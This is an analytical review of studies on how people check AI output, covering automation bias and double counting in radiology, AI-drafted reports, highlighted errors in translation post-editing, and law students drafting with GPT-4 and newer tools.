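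The patch raises the radiologist's odds of pneumonia from 1:9 to 3:7, multiplying them by about 3.9. A radiologist who treats the AI's 30% as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 3.9 again, arrives at 62%, and reports pneumonia, although the patient probably doesn't have it. Neglect reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence half its weight, multiplying the odds by about 2 instead of 3.9, the probability still rises from 30% to 46%.

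Double counting a confident prediction usually does less damage, because it pushes the radiologist further towards an answer that is already right. Neglect is the more harmful bias in those cases. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore improve their decisions when its predictions are confident and worsen them when its predictions are uncertain.

In the 2023 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Moehring suggests instead training AI systems to pick up information that radiologists tend to overlook, so that radiologists have less information to count twice. The remedy may differ between professions, because his team found that fact-checkers' main problem was overconfidence in their own information.

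In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the answers of all 227 radiologists in the three main versions of this experiment, using the average judgement of five experts as the reference standard. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists judged 15 possible findings on each X-ray, so the gain amounts to about one fewer error in every 13 X-rays. This may slightly overstate the benefit of AI, because 35 of the radiologists saw its predictions only on a second reading of the same images.

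Martin also found that less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI, as did those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy. For example, if two radiologists are each right 88% of the time, one who is 89% sure on average would be expected to gain more than one who is 97% sure. Radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy one standard deviation more closely tended to gain an extra 0.49 points, nearly as much as the average gain. But these are associations, and the link with confidence was not statistically significant when measured in two other ways.

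### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how wrong advice affects radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, each shown with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

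| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The 79.7% is the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were correct. Dratsch and colleagues didn't measure the radiologists' accuracy without AI, a limitation they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to rate, that would explain part of the fall.

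The suggestions were right in 28 of 40 cases, or 70%. Assuming the table's first column of percentages refers to those 28, inexperienced radiologists fixed 19.8% of the wrong suggestions and broke 20.3% of the right ones. With 30% of suggestions wrong, their fixes could offset a break rate of only 8.5%, so they would have been right more often if they had copied every suggestion. The most experienced radiologists fixed 45.5%, enough to offset a break rate of 19.5%, and broke 17.7%, so they did slightly better than the suggestions. Some of these breaks may be reasonable differences of opinion, since even expert readers often disagree about a rating.

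A more recent experiment included readings without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues. Ten readers assessed mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The final test set had 60 cases.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39%, a pull of 32 points by the measure used earlier for wrong drafts. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less often at particular spots in these images, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

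The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had marked as suspicious, specificity (the share that readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. As with omissions from a draft, an unmarked cancer may be harder to catch than a false alarm. But readers always used the AI on their second reading, and both results would also appear if they had become less willing to call patients back. A check would be whether they also recalled fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

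Scoring only radiologists' ratings can miss some of the harm from wrong AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, gave trainee radiologists wrong estimates of a patient's risk. Their BI-RADS ratings didn't get significantly worse, but their recommendations for what to do next did. In 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

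Correcting a larger share of initial errors (a higher f in the fix-and-break formula) also can't always make up for starting with more of them (a higher p). *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared cases where the first of two readers was an AI with cases where it was a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made that reading. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, 80.8% against 85.0%, because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

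All these experiments contained far more cancers or AI errors than ordinary screening does. Sánchez summarises the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was the same in both groups.

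MASAI is strong evidence of augmentation in live care. It doesn't test synergy, because it compared AI-supported reading only with human reading, not with AI alone. Its result is consistent with the laboratory results, because the benefit of correct advice can outweigh the harm from wrong advice when wrong advice is rare, even if it strongly influences readers, as in the ibuprofen example.

### Drafts and the time they save

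An AI-drafted report gives the radiologist both findings and a format. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes a small study that separated the effects of the two, with eight readers and 35 bedside chest X-rays. Compared with free text, a structured report form without AI made no clear difference to accuracy, but the form with AI help improved it, most for novices.

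Acosta and colleagues' pilot study tested complete draft reports, half of which contained deliberate errors. Median reporting time for a chest CT fell from 573 seconds with a standard template to 435 seconds with a draft. The study had only three readers, so each could greatly affect the results. One reader's average time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds.

The pilot doesn't report what share of the inserted errors readers corrected, which is the main thing that inserting errors can measure. The 30 reports written from drafts contained about 8 clinically significant errors, while those drafts must have contained roughly 15 or more inserted errors. Readers presumably corrected many of these, unless the inserted errors were often too minor to count as clinically significant. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct, which draws attention to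 false findings but can't reveal omissions.

In a study by Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues, described in Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays without AI-drafted reports, then with them. Average reading time fell 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Ratings of report quality improved, and the radiologists became more sensitive to certain findings. Because the drafts came second, practice and memory may account for some of these gains.

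Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* reports that, in Hong and colleagues' study of 756 chest X-rays, the share of drafts that radiologists approved unchanged rose considerably over time. Hong and colleagues took this as a sign of growing confidence. If the drafts weren't improving, the radiologists may have learned that the drafts were reliable or started to check them less carefully. Comparing the share of draft errors that radiologists fixed at the start and end of the study would help to distinguish these explanations.

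Time savings also depend on the drafting model and the person. At a debate at the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting, covered in the society's article *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Hong said that revising a draft can be as much work as writing a report. In her comparison of four models, 28% to 67% of reports were acceptable and 5% to 55% contained invented content, depending on the model. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* tested a different model with three radiologists. One wrote 27% faster with AI help and another 9% slower, though the slowdown could be due to chance. Overall, the time fell from 114.3 to 105.4 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

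### Drafts in live use

Huang and colleagues had much more data, from radiologists using drafts in ordinary work. They compared 11,980 X-ray reports written with drafts to 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they started using drafts. The average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 29.4 seconds with a margin of error of 21.5. Reporting times showed no clear change among colleagues who didn't use drafts, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation.

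The study was not randomised. Radiologists could choose whether to use the draft, so they may have used it on images where it looked helpful. They made about 31 word changes per 100 words in the median chest draft and about 63 in the median draft for other body parts. The time saved did not clearly differ between the two groups, which is another reason not to measure effort by the amount of editing.

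Radiologists then reviewed 400 reports that had started as drafts and 400 earlier reports, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy, but a comparison of this size can reliably detect only large effects. Suppose 3% of reports written without drafts contain a critical error, the rate that radiologists initially found among human reports in the MAIRA-X study. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the rate with drafts would have to reach about 7.4% for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The reviewers' four-point scale carries somewhat more information than a count of critical errors, but the comparison could still have missed a modest rise.

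Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to finished reports. There were 17 with drafts (about 0.14% of reports) and 16 without (about 0.13%). Someone has to notice an error before it gets an addendum, so a mistake that both the draft and the radiologist missed may never get one. Even after adjudication, the MAIRA-X panel found critical errors in 1.2% of human reports, about nine times the rate of addenda in Huang's study.

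The same approach has since produced a larger saving on CT scans, which take longer to report. According to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, Huang and colleagues estimated that drafts saved 5.7 minutes per report in a study of 52,230 scans. The comparison was again with reports from just before the draft period, matched by radiologist.

### A randomised trial with junior radiologists

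In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without drafts from the AI model Janus-Pro-CXR. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report. A senior radiologist reviewed and revised the reports before the hospital issued a final version.

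On a scale of 1 to 5, experts rated the junior radiologists' reports 4.12 on average without AI drafts and 4.36 with them, and reporting time fell from 147.6 to 120.6 seconds. A majority of the experts preferred the AI's unedited reports to the unaided radiologists' reports in only 30.4% of cases. The AI alone was therefore probably worse than the radiologists alone, and the two together did better than either. This looks like synergy, and it fits the finding in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis that synergy is more common when people are better than the AI.

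The size of the improvement in quality is much less certain than the paper's 95% interval of 0.216 to 0.283 suggests. The analysis treats the patients as independent, although only 10 radiologists worked in each group. A rough recalculation that assumes reports by the same radiologist are slightly correlated (r = 0.05, as in the earlier example) gives an interval of about 0.1 to 0.4, which is still above zero.

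When the experts had to choose between the two radiologists' reports, a majority preferred the one written with a draft in 54.3% of cases. With 296 patients, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 60%, so an even split is possible. Ratings also varied less with drafts, so the higher average rating may partly reflect fewer very poor reports.

Radiologists with AI drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, while those without drafts diagnosed it in 36.1% of the same patients, so at least 48 patients received conflicting diagnoses. Bai and colleagues suggest that the AI gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn an uncertain observation into a definite diagnosis. That added confidence would improve diagnosis if the patients had pneumonia and introduce new errors if they didn't.

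Bai and colleagues used the published reports as the reference standard. Senior radiologists had finalised those reports after seeing the junior radiologists' versions, including those based on AI drafts, so the reports are not an independent check.

### Changed answers in a brain MRI study

*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported how often AI help improved an answer and how often it made one worse. Six radiologists diagnosed 500 cases alone, and again six weeks later with a diagnosis and explanation from the language model DeepSeek-R1. They worked from written descriptions of the scans, not from the images.

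| Alone | With AI | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 362 |
| Wrong | Right | 104 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

The paper describes the 128 cases in the middle rows as altered with the support of AI, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse. A case counts as altered if the answer was correct in one session and incorrect in the other; nobody observed radiologists revising their answers. Some of the changes may have come only from reading the cases a second time, and the study can't show how many because no group read them twice without AI.

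If a second reading makes radiologists no better on average, the changes it causes add equally to the 104 and the 24, so the net gain of 80 cases is more reliable than either count. Some of that gain could still come from learning, because the AI session always came second.

The figure of 128 is the average of 150 for the junior radiologists and 106 for the senior ones, so it doesn't refer to a specific set of cases. The counts imply that accuracy rose from 77.2% to 93.2%, while the paper's main results give 74.6% and 90.6%. The gain is 16 percentage points in both versions.

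The 500 cases had 1,348 diagnoses in total, and an answer was correct only if it matched the patient's full set. An answer that corrected one diagnosis but left another wrong would not count as an improvement. The score also weighted all diagnoses equally, so missing a bleed counted no more than missing brain shrinkage or white-matter changes. These two findings are common in older people and made up more than half of the diagnoses.

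Subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain, was the only condition for which AI help did not improve accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mistook it for another kind of bleed. Wang and colleagues think junior radiologists may have relied on the AI and repeated its mistakes.

AI help was associated with corrections to 104 of the radiologists' 114 wrong answers (91%) and with new errors in 24 of their 386 right ones (6%). These percentages describe changes to the radiologists' answers, so they are not fix and break rates for the AI's suggestions. To find out how often the radiologists corrected the AI, an evaluator would also need to know which of its 500 suggestions were wrong.

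DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 87.1% of cases correctly in a separate set of 4,293 reports. Comparing this with the radiologists' 90.6% would be a poor test of synergy because the cases differed and the 87.1% is for a single answer, while the radiologists saw three possible diagnoses in difficult cases. When DeepSeek-R1 could give three answers in the larger set, the correct diagnosis was among them 97.6% of the time.

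### The scores that are missing

The main studies differ in which of the three scores they provide:

| Study | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dratsch and colleagues | No | Set by the researchers at 70% | Yes |
| Acosta and colleagues | Yes, with a template | No | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues, in Health Imaging | Yes | No | Yes |
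| Huang and colleagues | Yes, from earlier reports | Only by automatic comparison of texts | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, before senior review |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | On a separate set of reports | Yes |

Of the studies of drafts, only the one by Bai and colleagues had experts judge all three kinds of report for the same patients, and even its results don't show how many draft errors the radiologists fixed or how many correct statements they made wrong. The drafting models were small by current standards. The one that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 and 2024 had about 211 million parameters, and Janus-Pro-CXR had 1 billion. These studies therefore can't show whether the fix rate falls as drafts improve.

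Other researchers have compared AI reports with human ones but not with edited drafts. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study in which 88.4% of AI reports were acceptable by the standard criterion, a rate similar to that of radiologists' reports. Fewer of the AI reports than the radiologists' were good enough to use without revision. The AI reports were also more sensitive but less specific for abnormalities that needed referral, so a reviewer's main task would be to remove false alarms without removing true findings. The study doesn't show how well radiologists do that.

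*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies and rated none at low risk of bias. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers could not combine the results of any two for any outcome.

Newer trials use stronger designs. *Astra* (2026), which presents a model for drafting CT reports, includes an experiment with 40 chest and 40 abdominal scans. The researchers randomly split each set in half. Each radiologist had drafts for one half and none for the other, then swapped after two weeks, so the reading with a draft did not always come second. Senior radiologists scored the reports without knowing which had started as drafts. But only one scored each body region, so the experiment can't measure how much experts would have disagreed.

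AI-REPORT, a trial of AI-drafted chest CT reports, began in June 2026. According to Syfrah's *Evaluating a Text-Prompt AI Assistant for Chest CT Scans (AI-REPORT Study)*, doctors edit an AI draft for some cases and write from scratch for others. Senior doctors then judge the reports without knowing which method produced them. If the researchers save the original drafts and have the same senior doctors mark the errors in them, the trial could also provide the fix and break rates that earlier studies of drafts lack.

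## Evidence from translation post-editing

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation by hand. It is one of the easiest kinds of review to measure, because the source text, the machine's draft and the translator's final version all remain available. Researchers can also log every keystroke and pause. But post-editing doesn't provide a score for humans translating without the machine's draft.

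### Early evidence that drafts help

Green, Heer and Manning (2013) collected that score in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*. They hired professional translators to translate 27 sentences from English Wikipedia articles into Arabic, French or German, with 16 translators per language. They randomly chose which sentences came with a draft from Google Translate, and nobody translated the same sentence twice. Crowd workers then ranked the translations of each sentence.

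In all three languages, translators worked faster with drafts and produced translations that ranked higher. Earlier studies had disagreed, and some had found that post-editing saved time but lowered quality. The translators also typed less and paused longer with a draft, which Green and colleagues took as a sign that post-editing is more passive.

They also tested for priming, in which a draft steers the translator towards its wording. They counted the edits needed to turn each draft into each final translation. Translations that started from the draft were significantly closer to it than translations by people who had never seen it. The test needs this second group because two good translations of a sentence share many words anyway.

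This kind of priming isn't necessarily harmful anchoring. A translator loses nothing by keeping a correct phrase instead of inventing another, and quality improved in this experiment.

The crowd workers didn't rank the unedited machine drafts, so the experiment shows augmentation but can't test synergy. This hardly mattered in 2012, because machine translation was far worse than a skilled translator's work. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) cites studies in which AI translations of single sentences approached or surpassed human quality, and finds that AI models can also match people at correcting drafts. Experiments therefore now need to score the AI's work alone as well.

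### Highlighting suspected errors

As drafts improve, the remaining errors become harder to find, so some researchers have tried highlighting the passages most likely to be wrong. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested this on biomedical abstracts and social media posts with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six prepared reference edits, 24 edited the main texts and 12 judged the results.

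The 24 editors were divided into four groups. One group saw no highlights. Another saw highlights wherever at least two of three earlier translators had changed the draft, which served as a best case. A third saw highlights from a model trained on human error marks, and the last saw highlights where the translation system's uncertainty was high. The researchers sorted the editors by speed and randomly divided those of similar speed among the groups, so that no group got all the fast ones.

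Editing clearly raised the scores that professionals gave the translations using a method close to ESA. XCOMET, an automatic metric that predicts such scores, showed a smaller improvement, and none for the biomedical texts. An organisation that relied on the metric would have concluded that its translators added nothing to biomedical texts.

The researchers had also planted 13 critical errors, such as a wrong number or the wrong enzyme. Editors without highlights fixed 44% of them, and editors with highlights fixed 60% to 63%, depending on the type of highlight. The paper describes this as 16–20% more errors, but those figures are percentage points. Each condition had only six editors, so some of the difference may come from which editors were in each group.

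Editors corrected almost the same share of errors with all three types of highlights, although the highlights based on the system's uncertainty marked all 13 errors in both languages and the other two types marked less than two thirds of them. One planted error changed a finding of no significant differences into a finding of significant differences. Three of the six editors without highlights corrected it, as did two, two and three editors in the three groups with highlights.

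Most translators said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. This is hard for them to judge, because they would have to know what they would have noticed without the highlights. Several found the highlights distracting, because many of the marked passages were fine. No type of highlight made translators consistently faster.

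### Separating good highlights from influential ones

Translators edited highlighted text more often than other text. The highlights may have marked real problems, or translators may have felt obliged to change whatever was marked. To separate these explanations, Sarti and colleagues took texts edited by people who had never seen the highlights, worked out where the highlights would have been, and counted how many edits fell inside them.

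For the best-case highlights, the table gives the share of characters that translators edited. The figures for other text follow from the ratios in the paper.

| | Saw the highlights | Never saw them |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, highlighted text | 37% | 18% |
| Italian, other text | 8% | 3% |
| Dutch, highlighted text | 26% | 28% |
| Dutch, other text | 6% | 11% |

The right-hand column shows how good the highlights were. Dutch translators who never saw them edited 28% of the text that would have been highlighted and 11% of the rest, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio for Italian was 6. Random highlights would have given a ratio of about 1.2, so these highlights marked passages that translators wanted to change.

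Comparing the two columns measures how the highlights influenced editing. Italian translators who saw highlights edited at least twice as much as those who didn't, both inside and outside the highlighted passages. Dutch translators who saw highlights edited the highlighted passages about as often as those who didn't, but edited the rest about half as often. If the highlights caused this drop, they led Dutch translators to pay less attention to unmarked text, so errors the tool had missed would be more likely to survive there.

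The groups may also have differed in how much their translators tended to edit. Each condition had only three translators per language, and one of the Dutch translators working without highlights edited 32% of the characters in the social media posts, compared with 7% and 18% for the other two.

Projection works for any aid that marks suspicious passages, as long as some reviewers work without the aid. But projection counts edits, which can be unnecessary or wrong. Judges' counts of major errors were mixed for the same best-case highlights. Italian translations averaged 6 major errors with the highlights and 19 without, compared with 55 in the unedited drafts. Dutch translations averaged 32 with the highlights and 24 without, compared with 39 in the unedited drafts.

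### More critical errors fixed, but the same average quality

Highlights had a larger effect in *Smarter edits?*, an experiment by van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026). Eight professional translators each edited eight 200-word texts translated from English into Dutch, two in each of four conditions. Every text contained two planted critical errors, so the translators had 32 chances per condition to fix one.

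| Condition | Critical errors fixed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 20 (62.5%) |
| Highlights from an error-detection model | 29 (90.6%) |
| Highlights where an AI editor would change the draft | 29 (90.6%) |
| The AI editor's highlights and suggested corrections | 27 (84.4%) |

These counts follow from the paper's percentages. The paper gives different counts (80, 125, 125 and 121) and refers to 128 errors per condition. But 128 is the total number of chances across all four conditions, and 125 out of 128 would be 98%, not the reported 90.6%.

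Translators fixed 90.6% of critical errors when all of them were highlighted, but no tool in the study found them all. The error-detection model found 11 of the 16 planted errors and the AI editor found 10, so the researchers highlighted the rest by hand. If translators fix 90.6% of highlighted errors and 62.5% of the others, they would have fixed 80% to 82% with the tools' highlights alone. The rate would be lower if highlights make translators check unmarked text less carefully.

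Average quality scores did not differ significantly between conditions, which is consistent with the result for critical errors. With highlights, translators fixed about 0.6 more critical errors per text. If a text has ten sentences and a critical error lowers one sentence's score by 60 points, fixing 0.6 more errors raises the text's average by only 3 or 4 points out of 100. A difference that small could easily fail to reach significance in a study with eight translators and one rater.

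The translators' impressions were unreliable both when they perceived an effect and when they didn't. Five of the eight thought that highlights made no difference to the errors they caught. With suggested corrections, six thought they worked faster and seven thought the quality improved, but van Tellingen and colleagues measured no significant gain in speed or quality. Translators accepted about half of the suggestions.

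### Two GPT-5 drafts and two verdicts

A draft's style can also affect how well people check it. In a study by Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 12 students edited a French translation of a 594-word newspaper editorial. Each student was randomly assigned one of two versions produced by GPT-5. One came from a plain request to translate, and the other from a prompt that asked for varied, natural French and no phrasing copied from English.

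The idiomatic draft had fewer errors than the literal draft (24 versus 31), but students left 70.8% of its errors untouched, compared with 49.2% of those in the literal draft. The table shows the two annotators' counts, averaged over the six students in each group.

| Average per text | Literal draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Corrected | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Left untouched | 15.3 | 17.0 |
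| Changed but not fully corrected | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Introduced by the student | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Errors after editing | 27.3 | 22.3 |

(The three middle rows for the idiomatic draft add up to slightly less than 24, apparently because the annotators did not assign every marked error to a category.)

The literal draft was better to review by two measures. Students missed a much smaller share of its errors and left slightly fewer errors untouched. But the finished texts that began as the idiomatic draft contained about five fewer errors, because that draft had fewer to begin with and students introduced fewer new ones.

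The right measure depends on the decision. An agency choosing which draft to give its translators should compare the finished texts, while someone designing training for post-editors needs to know which errors they miss. Error severity could still reverse the agency's choice. The annotators thought some errors in the idiomatic draft were more serious. If the errors left after editing that draft were on average more than 22% worse than those left after editing the literal draft, the literal draft would be the better choice.

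Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that students trusted the fluent text too much, or became less alert because it needed fewer changes. Its sentences also followed the English less closely, which makes comparison with the source harder. The experiment can't separate these causes from the effect of the errors themselves, because the two drafts contained different errors. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), which covers a much larger set of texts, reports that human editors were barely more likely to change the more literal passages in human drafts (a correlation of 0.03).

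### Subject experts and translators

Knowledge of the subject may matter as much as skill in translation. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who edited French translations of research abstracts about language technology. Three commercial systems produced the drafts. One group had 16 experts in language technology, and the other had four people drawn from translators, linguists, and students and teachers of translation.

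The researchers marked errors in 24 drafts that both groups had edited, and scored the texts with MQM-style penalties. The unedited drafts averaged 61.67 out of 100. The translators raised the average to 77.91 and the experts to 87.22.

| | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Draft errors fixed | 255 | 194 |
| Draft errors left or still wrong after a change | 98 | 164 |
| New errors in correct passages | 33 | 26 |
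| Errors after editing | 131 | 190 |

The experts fixed 72% of the errors and the translators 54%. Much of the difficulty was in technical terms, where the drafts had between 4.5 and 8.1 errors per text, depending on the system. Experts left 1.6 of these errors per text and translators left 2.6. The experts introduced slightly more errors because they rewrote many more passages that were already correct. About a quarter of those rewrites made the text wrong, compared with a third of the translators' rewrites of correct passages.

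The comparison favours the experts, because Minder and colleagues encouraged them to edit translations of their own papers. An author knows what a sentence was meant to say even when the English is unclear. There were also only four translators, so one weak editor could noticeably change their average, and all the critical errors in their work came from a single text. The result suggests that subject knowledge helps, but it can't show how much.

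An automatic metric again missed most of the improvement. COMET, which is related to XCOMET, rose by less than one point in each group. The COMET scores cover all 337 edited abstracts, while the researchers marked only 24 by hand, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the difference in texts is unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially since *QE4PE* found the same pattern.

DeepL's drafts scored highest before editing, but after editing Systran's averaged 89.68 and DeepL's 84.53. This could be due to chance, since only 24 drafts were divided among the three systems. It is still a reason to test a new translation system with the people who will review its output before buying it, rather than judging it by its unedited drafts alone.

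### When editing adds little

The number of new errors per 100 errors fixed is a simple check on whether editing helps. Editing reduces the total number of errors if this figure is below 100 and increases it if the figure is above 100. Unlike the break rate, this figure doesn't require counting the correct passages that editors left unchanged.

| Editors and drafts | Fix rate | New errors per 100 fixed |
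|---|---|---|
| Experts, commercial systems | 72% | 13 |
| Translators, commercial systems | 54% | 13 |
| Students, literal GPT-5 draft | 31% | 58 |
| Students, idiomatic GPT-5 draft | 16% | 89 |

The figures for the two student studies in the section on tracing errors were 67 and 76. Students' lack of experience probably explains part of the contrast with the first two rows. But under the fix-and-break formula, the figure also rises as drafts improve, even if the editors' skill stays the same. None of these experiments gave experienced professionals drafts from a model as strong as GPT-5, so they can't show which explanation matters more.

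Professionals can also fail to reduce the number of errors. In *QE4PE*, Dutch translators who saw highlights from the trained model finished with an average of 134 errors, as many as in the draft. Their work was still worthwhile, because major errors fell from 39 to 30 while minor ones rose from 95 to 104. With a penalty of 5 for each major error and 1 for each minor one, the total fell from 290 to 254. It fell further, to 197, for translators who saw no highlights.

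Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes an older study in which reviewers did not make significantly more changes to raw machine output than to text that a translator had already edited. Tamchyna, who discussed the findings with Slator, suspected that the reviewers expected the translations to be correct. If so, the result is evidence that they reviewed inattentively, and it does not show that the raw output was good enough to leave unedited.

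Experiments with AI editors show more clearly how editing can spoil a strong draft. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), the stronger of two models produced literary translations that scored 85.7. When the weaker model edited them, the score fell by about 10 points. When the stronger model edited its own drafts, the score rose by 1.6 to 4.1 points, depending on the method. The stronger model also raised the weaker model's drafts from about 65 to as much as 88.3, close to the 89.8 it reached by editing its own.

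The final score therefore depended more on the editor than on the draft, probably because these models rewrote text throughout instead of finding and correcting faults. Human editors tend to change less. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, they changed 52.2% of the segments in human drafts, while AI models changed 87% to 99%. A person who translates less well than the drafting model would probably do less damage than a weak AI editor, because the person would keep more of the draft.

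## Evidence from legal drafting and court review

Unlike a translation, a new contract or legal memo has no source text to check it against, so researchers have mostly asked experts to grade the finished document. Their trials show whether law students write better with AI, but usually not how the AI would have scored alone or what the students changed in its drafts.

### Drafting with GPT-4 in 2023

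In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), 59 students and recent graduates of the University of Minnesota Law School completed four drafting tasks. One group used GPT-4 for a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) and a contract, and the other used it for a section of an employee handbook and a client memo.

| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4, on a 4.0 scale (95% interval) | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 |
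|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) | 161 | 122 |
| Contract | +0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) | 70 | 48 |
| Employee handbook | +0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) | 37 | 29 |
| Client memo | −0.07 (−0.34 to 0.18) | 244 | 216 |

GPT-4 saved time on every task but clearly improved only the contracts. The memo result is compatible with a loss of about a third of a grade, such as from B+ to B, so GPT-4 may have made the memo worse.

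The researchers graded the work themselves without knowing who had used GPT-4. Each task had a single grader, which kept the standard consistent but left no way to measure how much a second grader would have disagreed. Students recorded their own time and received a flat fee, so they had a reason to finish early, whereas lawyers who bill by the hour have the opposite incentive. The trial had no AI-alone arm.

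### Better grades with newer tools

Daniel Schwarcz and other colleagues repeated the exercise with two newer tools, in a trial described in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). The tools were o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. According to Michigan Law (2025), each of 127 students did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent.

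Quality rose on four of the six tasks, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Legal analysis also improved on three tasks with o1-preview. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and a client may lose more from one legal error than they gain from clearer writing.

Both tools saved time on five of the six tasks. LawNext reports productivity gains of up to 140% with o1-preview. But the largest quality gain (28%) and the largest time saving (28%) would together raise quality per hour by only 78%. The 140% figure may come from averaging each student's ratio of quality to time, which gives extra weight to very fast students.

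This trial had no AI-alone arm either. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, Schwarcz argues that the important question is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it. That comparison tests for augmentation, and it suits a profession in which a lawyer must take responsibility for the work. But a law firm can't use it to learn whether its lawyers' editing improves the AI's drafts or makes them worse.

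In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then judged answers without knowing who or what had written them. According to Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, the AI's answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. If an AI can do this well alone, people who do better with AI than without it in a trial may only be catching up with the AI.

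### Revising a memo with AI

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial at Minnesota that reversed the usual roles: about 100 students wrote a memo and then revised it with AI. Students with weaker drafts often improved them, but those with stronger drafts sometimes made them worse.

Schwarcz, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, though he calls it speculation. The students had about 20 minutes for the revision, at the end of a three-hour session. He suspects that they were tired and deferred too much to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made precise wording vaguer in ways they didn't notice.

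Chance could also produce part of the pattern. Suppose every memo deserves 80 points, but a grader's scores vary at random between 70 and 90. If the grader marks the same memos again, those that first got 90 and those that first got 70 will both average 80, so the strong memos will seem to get worse and the weak ones better. A group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the pattern came from chance or tiredness, but every student used AI at this stage.

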